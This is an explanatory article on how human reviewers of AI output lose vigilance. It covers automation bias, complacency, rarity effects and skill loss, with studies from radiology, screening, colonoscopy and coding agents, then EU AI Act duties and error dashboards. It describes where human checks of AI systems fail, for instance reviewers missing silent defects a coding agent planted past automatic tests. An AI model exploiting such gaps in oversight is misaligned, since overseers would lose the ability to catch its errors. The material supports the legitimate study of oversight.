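# Feedback and error dashboards for keeping human oversight of AI active

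## How people check AI output, and how checking fails

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. In its simplest form, one person, the reviewer, looks at what the system produces and accepts, changes or rejects it. Radiologists do this with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and insurance staff do it with automated decisions on claims. People who check a mostly reliable machine tend to check less as time passes, and they may lose the skill to check well. Researchers knew about this problem from aviation long before current AI systems. One proposed remedy is feedback, often through an error dashboard, which shows error figures over time for the AI, the reviewers or both. Whether feedback helps depends a good deal on why the checking failed, and it can fail for several reasons.

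### What a reviewer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or having the system retrained. One of the paper's examples is software that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist who corrects a wrong report on one patient is overseeing the system, and so is a designer who tracks its accuracy over many scans and retrains it when the accuracy drifts. But only the radiologist can stop a particular wrong report before somebody acts on it. For that reason, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), treats real-time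 checking as the kind that can matter most.

Verification effort is the time and work a reviewer spends independently finding out whether an output is right. A claims reviewer spends a lot of effort when comparing the AI's decision with the policy and the invoices, and almost none when just reading the AI's summary and clicking "approve", but the log shows the same approval in both cases.

Organisations and legislators rely on human reviewers because technical safeguards leave some risk, and a person with the power to reject an output seems a natural way to deal with it. Gaube and colleagues write that people in many fields see human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but they warn that it fails easily and that, when badly designed, it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The EDPS gives the example of the British exams regulator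 Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but feedback would not have helped the group because it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

In a second case from the same briefing, people had the authority to overrule a tool, but it is unclear how much they used it. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. That seems right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence that officers were deferring to the tool, because careful officers would also agree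 frequently with a tool that was usually correct. Better evidence would come from what officers did when the tool was wrong.

### Four ways for checking to fail

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

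When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers gave the right grade on 79.7% of mammograms, moderately experienced readers on 81.3%, and very experienced readers on 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong on average. Inexperienced readers were also the most swayed by suggestions that were too alarming, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' score for degree of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

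These numbers compare two kinds of case, so they do not show that anybody's checking declined over time. Part of the gap probably reflects the help that readers got from correct suggestions, since the comparison includes no unaided readings. Dratsch and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final grade, so we cannot tell whether the readers looked less closely or looked properly and then deferred.

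Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists that may show complacency. Median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader finds) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave a cancer case the all-clear. Readers also fixated on those cases less often and for less time. AuntMinnie calls all of this automation bias. The missed cancers do fit that label as omission errors, but the shorter looking suggests complacency.

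*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap in practice and that attention plays a central role in both. It also finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias, according to the review, affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

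The vigilance decrement is the tendency to get worse at detecting rare events during a single spell of monitoring, even without automated advice. An airport screener might spot a knife on the X-ray in the fifth minute of a session but, as attention declines, miss a similar one in the fortieth. A break is the obvious remedy, but it may not help with complacency, which can be present from the first minute of a fresh shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads also lower vigilance in doctors.

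Skill loss is a decline in the ability to do or judge the work without the AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is one before-and-after comparison, and something other than the AI may have changed in between, so Sánchez treats results of this kind as signals that need further testing. Still, the case shows how skill loss differs from automation bias, in that it persists when the AI is off and there is no recommendation to follow.

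### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

In an invented example with round numbers, a claims reviewer at an insurance company checks 200 AI decisions a day. At launch, the AI's error rate $p$ is 0.05, so 10 of the 200 decisions are wrong. After an update, $p$ falls to 0.02, and 4 are wrong.

The reviewer's hit rate $h$ is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose $h$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.02. At launch, the reviewer catches 8 of the 10 wrong decisions, misses 2, and rejects about 4 of the 190 correct ones.

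Neither figure alone measures how well the reviewer can tell right from wrong. Somebody who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with this problem, combines the two into a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.80)$ is 0.842 and $z(0.02)$ is −2.054. The formula assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold. In this model, d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on where the reviewer puts the threshold. The model also assumes that impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which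 may not quite hold for real reviewers. For the claims reviewer, d′ = 0.842 + 2.054, or about 2.90.

If the hit rate falls to 0.60, there are at least two possible explanations. The reviewer may have become less willing to reject outputs. If $f$ has also dropped to about 0.004, then d′ = 0.253 + 2.642, which is again about 2.90. The reviewer can still tell wrong outputs from right ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to reject one. If $f$ is still 0.02, d′ has fallen to about 2.31 and the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. The table adds the daily consequences and the override rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes.

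| Situation | $h$ | $f$ | d′ | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day | Correct outputs rejected per day | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, reviewer at their best | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.9% |
| Launch, less willing to reject | 0.60 | 0.004 | 2.90 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| Launch, less able to tell | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 6 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| After update, reviewer at their best | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.6% |

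A manager who watches only the override rate would have trouble telling a reviewer who has grown reluctant to reject from one who is as good as ever and has a better AI to check. Their override rates are 3.4% and 3.6%, but the reluctant reviewer lets 4 wrong decisions through every day, while the other lets through fewer than one.

The two faults need different treatment. A reluctant reviewer needs a reason to reject more readily, and training in how to recognise errors would not address that. For a reviewer with a lower d′, the right treatment depends on the cause, which d′ does not identify. Skill loss would lower it, but so would complacency, because a reviewer who no longer opens the invoices has less to judge by, however skilled they are. Telling these two causes apart requires a separate measure of verification effort.

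The last row of the table also suggests why reviewers might become reluctant to reject output. After the update, the reviewer's wrongful rejections (3.9 a day) outnumber the real catches (3.2), even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Rejecting less can feel sensible, and it would be if a missed error did no more harm than a wrongful rejection.

### Why ordinary work gives little feedback

Reviewers mostly can't learn to correct these faults from the work itself, because a missed error usually leaves no trace. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses a claim and the reviewer confirms the refusal. The claimant may never appeal, and an appeal may go to a different department months later. If the AI wrongly pays a claim, the person paid has little reason to report it. Reviewers are more likely to hear about it when they wrongly reject the AI's decision, since a colleague has to redo the decision and may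 notice that the AI was right. The little feedback reviewers get therefore probably overrepresents their false alarms, which again encourages them to reject less.

Meanwhile approval nearly always turns out fine. After the update, a reviewer who approved all 200 decisions unread would be right 196 times.

Sometimes the organisation cannot supply the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many decisions under human oversight, it is difficult, if not impossible, to identify what the true, unbiased outcome would have been. An insurance claim can at least be checked against the policy wording. But if police hold a suspect because a tool predicts reoffending, nobody finds out what the suspect would have done if released.

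Five measures try to supply the missing information, and people often run them together:

- Showing the AI's error rate gives reviewers $p$, overall or by type of case, so that they know how many errors to expect.
- Outcome feedback tells a reviewer, after a decision, whether the AI or the reviewer was right.
- Planted errors are known mistakes that an organisation mixes into the work to test whether reviewers catch them.
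- Measuring reviewers' behaviour means recording what they do, such as how long they spend on a case and how often they override the AI, and using those records as feedback.
- Closed-loop correction uses reviewers' corrections to change the AI, and then tells the reviewers what changed.

A display of the AI's error rate and a planted-error test can't replace each other, because the display contains no information about $h$ and the test contains none about $p$.

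### What the EU AI Act requires

Several countries have rules on human involvement in automated decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among those with less specific rules. The European Union's AI Act is more detailed. For "high-risk" systems, it divides the work between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

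Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

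According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer, whose choices about workload and working conditions help to cause it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will simply tell reviewers that automation bias exists. If the 2010 review is right that instructions do not prevent the bias, such a notice would achieve very little. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Article to require measures that actually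 reduce the bias, but they warn that providers could overdo it and make reviewers too ready to reject good outputs (in the terms above, raising $f$ along with $h$). Neither Article specifies a hit rate or expressly obliges anyone to tell reviewers how well they are doing.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I covers. Articles 14 and 26 will not, however, apply to the products in Section B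 of Annex I, a list that now includes machinery. Only a handful of other provisions apply to those products, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The rules cover a high-risk system marketed before they start to apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until the high-risk rules apply, the closest duty in force is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the Omnibus softened. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

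## How checking declines over minutes, months and years

A claims reviewer might miss an AI's wrong decision because they have been reading for forty minutes without a break, because the AI has been right all week, or because they have not assessed a claim on their own since last year. These declines happen over different periods and need different remedies. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, in different professions and with different measures, and much of the evidence predates current AI.

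### Within a single session

People who watch for rare events often get worse at it within the first 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding, according to *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss organisation that studies and trains airport screeners. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can recover it. Another is that monitoring is so dull that their minds wander. A third is that people may stay attentive but, after half an hour with nothing to report, want stronger evidence before they report anything.

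Sensitivity (d′) falls when a person's attention runs out or wanders, because they take in less of what is on the screen, but it stays the same if only their readiness to respond changes. Workload helps to separate depletion from boredom, since a heavier load should speed up depletion but might keep a bored person's mind on the task. The advice also differs, since depleted people need rest and bored people need variety.

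EU rules for airport screening are based on the assumption that checking declines over minutes. Screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch and then spend at least ten minutes away from them. CASRA tested this with Oslo Airport, which was introducing remote screening, where staff view the images in an office instead of at the checkpoint. Screeners judged simulated cabin bags for an hour, with up to twelve seconds per image. One group worked in three 20-minute sessions with ten-minute breaks, and the other worked straight through.

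The hit rate stayed stable for the whole hour in both groups, while the false-alarm rate fell slightly during the first 20 minutes and then levelled off. This means that d′, if anything, went up, perhaps because the screeners were getting used to the test. The group without breaks reported more stress (1.7 against 1.4 on a five-point scale), so the breaks reduced stress but did not improve detection.

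Meuter and Lacherez (2016), as described by CASRA, got a different result at real checkpoints. X-ray machines there can project images of fictional weapons into passengers' bags, and the records show which ones screeners caught. When workload was high, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. This link to workload is evidence for depletion and against boredom. But the hit rate could also fall because screeners grow more reluctant to stop bags, and distinguishing these explanations would require the false-alarm rate as well.

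The test conditions may explain why one group of screeners declined and the other did not. CASRA points out that its participants knew they were in a test, worked in a quiet office and came from a single airport. People who know they are being tested for an hour have a good reason to concentrate throughout. CASRA also warns that doing this once is different from doing it several times a day for months.

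It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that observers in the older vigilance experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a screener examines a complex image that stays in view until they move on. Most AI review resembles screening in this respect, and many reviewers also set their own pace. Nobody appears to have measured, minute by minute, how well people detect errors in text or code from current AI systems, so a 20-minute limit for AI reviewers would be a guess, though it might be sensible.

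### When errors become rare

A reviewer's hit rate can also fall because the AI gets better and its errors become rarer. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% of the bags did.

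When targets are rare, people's searches seem to change in at least two ways. People become more reluctant to say that a target is there, so hits and false alarms both fall. They also look at fewer objects in each image, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports. The usual explanation for the shorter search, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who almost never find anything learn to give up sooner (a lower "quitting threshold"). Rarity can therefore reduce verification effort as well as readiness to reject, and a reviewer affected in both ways would need more than encouragement to reject.

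Professionals are not immune. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and in US airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one of the seven raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It consisted of short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, placed among the long stretches in which targets were rare and people got none. False alarms rose as well, which suggests that the bursts mostly made people readier to respond. (This result is part of the case for planting known errors in reviewers' work.)

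The share of targets missed, taken alone, makes the effect look worse than it is. In 1,000 bags at 50% prevalence, there are 500 targets, and missing 7% of them means 35 misses. At 1% prevalence there are 10 targets, and missing 30% of them means 3 misses. The person has become a much weaker safeguard, yet far fewer targets get through. The same could happen with an AI whose error rate falls. The organisation would see fewer bad outcomes while its reviewers caught a shrinking share of the errors, and it might not find out until the AI's error rate rose again.

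It would therefore be optimistic to assume that the invented claims reviewer's hit rate stays at 0.80 after the update that cut the AI's errors from 10 a day to 4. It is hard to say how far the rate would fall, because the laboratory studies mostly compare targets in half of the images with targets in 1% or 2% of them, and the AI's errors were already fairly rare, at 5%, before the update. The tasks also differ, since the studies involve spotting something like a knife in a picture, while the reviewer has to notice that a refusal misreads a policy.

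### After a run of steady performance

So far, the person has searched for targets without automated help. A machine did the searching in the classic demonstration of complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993).

The researchers had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

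After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the type of reliability made no difference. So the failures were not especially hard to see. Time on task alone doesn't explain the result either, since it should have affected people who only monitored at least as much.

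The constant condition included low reliability as well as high, which suggests that complacency depends on how steady a system is as well as on how much people trust it. People may stop checking a machine once it becomes predictable, even if its performance is mediocre. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time, every week, is predictable in this way.

To help reviewers stay alert, an organisation could reduce the number of other tasks that compete with checking, which is more sensible than making its AI worse every ten minutes. A reviewer who answers the phone and drafts letters between claims is more like the participants who were also flying and managing fuel. Setting aside protected time for checking seems more promising than relying on experience, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices. Protected time has not been tested with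 people reviewing current AI, and the 1993 experiments covered hours of use, not months.

Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments relied more on AI assistance over time when it was designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. If this is right, the design of the assistance matters as well as its accuracy. But the article is a summary for policymakers and gives no sample sizes, durations or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is or how quickly it develops.

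### People overseeing AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and editing code with little step-by-step instruction. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One examined the system's work closely at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Some interviewees knew they were checking less, and one of them thought the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only after something went wrong.

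Twelve people's memories can't establish how common this is, so the researchers ran an experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect that the task's automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

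Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check. But in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of those they did not realise that it did. A log that counted checks would therefore have made most of these participants look conscientious.

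Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The fix rate did not rise with experience of using AI agents. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the defect.

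The result closest to complacency is how often participants fixed a silent defect after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people stop checking carefully again, because only six people contributed those 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the finding suggestive. Participants also caught about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the effect of the failure had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39% rather than fallen to 9%. Chance, or differences between the people in the two groups, may account for much of the gap.

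Detection rose over the session as a whole, with participants fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap. Because everyone saw their results, the experiment can't separate the effect of that feedback from the effects of practice and suspicion. Unlike most of the older research, it measures error detection with a current kind of AI, but it covers only one session of short tasks with deliberately inserted defects. Confident participants missed errors, but the experiment didn't test whether they would miss more after six months with the same agent.

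### Months and years

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for expecting a longer-term decline. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation takes over routine work and leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails. But people learn how to step in by doing the routine work, so automation takes away the practice they need.

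Someone who assessed claims by hand for ten years may gradually lose the ability to spot an odd refusal, and a successor who has only ever approved or rejected the AI's decisions may never develop it. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) worry most about people who never learn the skill. Their example is a trainee surgeon who gets good at verifying the AI's treatment plans without learning how to produce one.

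*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which Sánchez cites, is the best-known evidence of skill loss with AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video image. From then on, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

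The share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% before (226 of 795) to 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so this detection rate depends on who came in for an examination as well as on how well the doctors looked. The mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors were presumably busier too. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to separate lost skill from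 reduced effort.

The confounding is hard to dismiss because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Yet randomised trials have found that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors in the comparison arm. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if something else, such as the different patients or the heavier workload, had lowered detection both with and without AI.

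The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell further at centres that started with higher ones, which is what regression to the mean would produce (unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the study gives no sign that doctors were missing more of these dangerous growths. However, they were rare enough that the study might not have picked up a change.

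A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
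|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Only the inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on, so the experienced ones may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14), and about a year and a half of ordinary learning between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill in that group.

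For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). A drop as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely for the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one would fit both studies.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If timing is the reason, the decline may fade once doctors stop using the AI. It then looks more like a habit of relaxed searching that carries over from one day to the next than a loss of skill, and doctors may only need a spell without the AI rather than retraining.

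Other colonoscopy studies also suggest that decline is not inevitable. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over the three years after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures when they worked independently, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence supports taking skill loss seriously and testing for it, but not putting a figure on how fast reviewers lose their skill.

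The obvious precaution is to work regularly without the AI. Vaishya and Vaish propose "AI-off" assessments and case discussions in which trainees commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. They compare this with aviation, where the US regulator expects pilots to keep practising manual flying. Their article is an editorial that gives reasons for the idea but does not report a trial of it. In a claims department, assessing a monthly batch of claims without the AI would also show whether a reviewer's own judgement was declining.

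These colonoscopy studies all involve specialised software that flags growths on a video image. There seems to be no comparable research that follows people who review a language model's answers or a coding agent's work for months and then tests what they can do without the AI. One programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding was "getting rusty", which is a reason to run such a study but can't replace it.

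### When checking less is sensible

Checking less over time can be reasonable. Checking takes time, and people use AI largely to save time. Someone who checks a reliable system's work as closely in its third year as in its first week is wasting effort that could go to harder cases. Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked according to the stakes, and a participant in the experiment said the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Such people are complacent only if the system's failures warrant more checking than they do, and a decline in checking doesn't show that by itself.

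To call the decline complacency, one needs a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Suppose the insurance company decides that its claims reviewer may let through no more than two wrong decisions a day on average. At launch, with 10 errors a day, a hit rate of 0.80 just meets the standard, and a fall to 0.60 breaks it, since the reviewer then misses 4. After the update there are 4 errors a day. The same fall to 0.60 means 1.6 misses, which is within the standard. The reviewer's behaviour has changed by the same amount in both cases, but only at launch is it complacent. (Where the standard should lie depends on what checking costs and what a missed error costs.)

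The 1993 experiment is open to the same question. Its participants also had to track a target and manage fuel, and they might have reasonably neglected the system monitor to do those jobs well. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same jobs and caught more failures, so better monitoring was possible. But whether the others were wrong to monitor less also depends on how the extra monitoring affected tracking and fuel management.

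This defence of light checking has limits. An average error rate can hide a type of case on which the AI does badly, and a reviewer who has become less careful with every case will miss those errors too. The AI may also get worse. If the claims system went back to 10 errors a day, a reviewer who had settled at a hit rate of 0.60 would fail to meet the standard again, and would have no particular reason to notice. An organisation that keeps reviewers partly to catch errors in weeks when the AI does badly has to set a standard that accounts for those weeks.

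Checking less is reasonable only if people know roughly how much risk they are taking. The participants who missed silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were mostly confident that their solutions met every requirement. Nobody had told them how often the agent was wrong, and they had not knowingly accepted the risk.

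## Showing reviewers the AI's error rate

An organisation could tell its reviewers how often the AI is wrong, for instance on a dashboard beside the cases they are working on. If the error rate is low, reviewers may reasonably decide to check less, because it shows there are few errors to find, even though one might expect this information to make them check more.

### When a check pays for itself

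Suppose that a check costs $c$ and that catching an error saves $L$. If the AI's error rate is $p$ and the reviewer's hit rate when checking is $h$, a check saves $phL$ on average, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{hL}$$

Suppose each check takes €2 of the claims reviewer's time, $h$ is 0.8, and an uncaught wrong decision costs the insurer €100. The threshold is then 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. At launch the AI was wrong 5% of the time, so the average check saved €4, twice what it cost. After the update the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the average check saves €1.60, which is less than it costs, so a dashboard that accurately shows 2% gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

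A reviewer who checks less after seeing a low error rate has responded correctly if the organisation wants the dashboard to produce the right amount of checking. But if it wants reviewers to keep checking actively whatever the error rate, accurately displaying a low rate works against that aim.

The other quantities in the formula matter too, and a display of $p$ does nothing to change them. A reviewer whose hit rate has slipped to 0.6 faces a threshold of 3.3%, so people who have become worse at finding errors also have less reason to look for them. Wrongful rejections raise the threshold as well. If each one costs $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, a check pays when

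$$p > \frac{c + fR}{hL + fR}$$

With $f$ at 0.02 and $R$ at €10, that comes to 2.7%.

The threshold changes most when we account for who bears the loss. The reviewer spends the time, but the insurer pays for most of the mistakes. If the reviewer feels only a tenth of the €100 loss, because a missed error rarely comes back to them, their threshold is 25%. An AI deployed for claims is unlikely to be wrong that often, so no realistic error rate on the dashboard would change what this reviewer does.

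Displaying the error rate should also affect reviewers differently depending on what rate they expected. A reviewer who expected 0.5% has a reason to check more after reading "2%" (though in this example not a strong enough one), while a reviewer who expected 10% has a reason to check less. An organisation could find out whether its reviewers are likely to check more or less by asking them to guess the rate before it turns on the display.

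### What the average hides

The 2% is an average, and the AI probably makes more errors on some kinds of claims than on others. Suppose a tenth of the claims involve treatment abroad, and the AI gets 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2% (0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%). Checking a foreign claim saves €8.80 on average, which clearly makes it worthwhile, but checking any other claim saves only €0.80, which is clearly too little. At 200 decisions a day, the options compare as follows.

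| What the reviewer checks | Cost of checking per day | Errors caught per day | Loss from missed errors per day | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 0 | €400 | €400 |
| Everything | €400 | 3.2 | €80 | €480 |
| Foreign claims only | €40 | 1.8 | €224 | €264 |

Someone who sees only the overall figure would pick the first row over the second and not know that the third was available. So a useful display has to break the error rate down by types of case that a reviewer can recognise before deciding whether to check. It should also separate errors by cost, since the threshold depends on $L$. If wrongly refusing an operation costs €100 and wrongly paying for a pair of glasses costs €30, the thresholds are 2.5% and 8.3%.

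There is a limit to how finely anyone can slice the figures. Somebody has to establish independently which decisions were wrong, and the finer the breakdown, the fewer audited cases there are of each type. Two errors in 20 audited foreign claims would fit any true rate from about 3% to 30%. Eleven errors in 100 would narrow that to roughly 6% to 19%, which is enough to tell the reviewer that these claims deserve a check. (Error figures built from reviewers' own reports are cheaper, but they leave out every error that the reviewers missed.)

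### A running record of the AI's performance

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested something close to an error dashboard. They recruited 108 people with no medical expertise in diabetes and showed them 20 pairs of meals. For each pair, participants chose the meal that would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They chose first on their own, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time after seeing one of six kinds of extra support. For 18 of them the support was a bar chart of how often the AI and they themselves had been right on earlier questions. (The chart therefore also gave people some feedback on their own decisions, which is a separate measure.)

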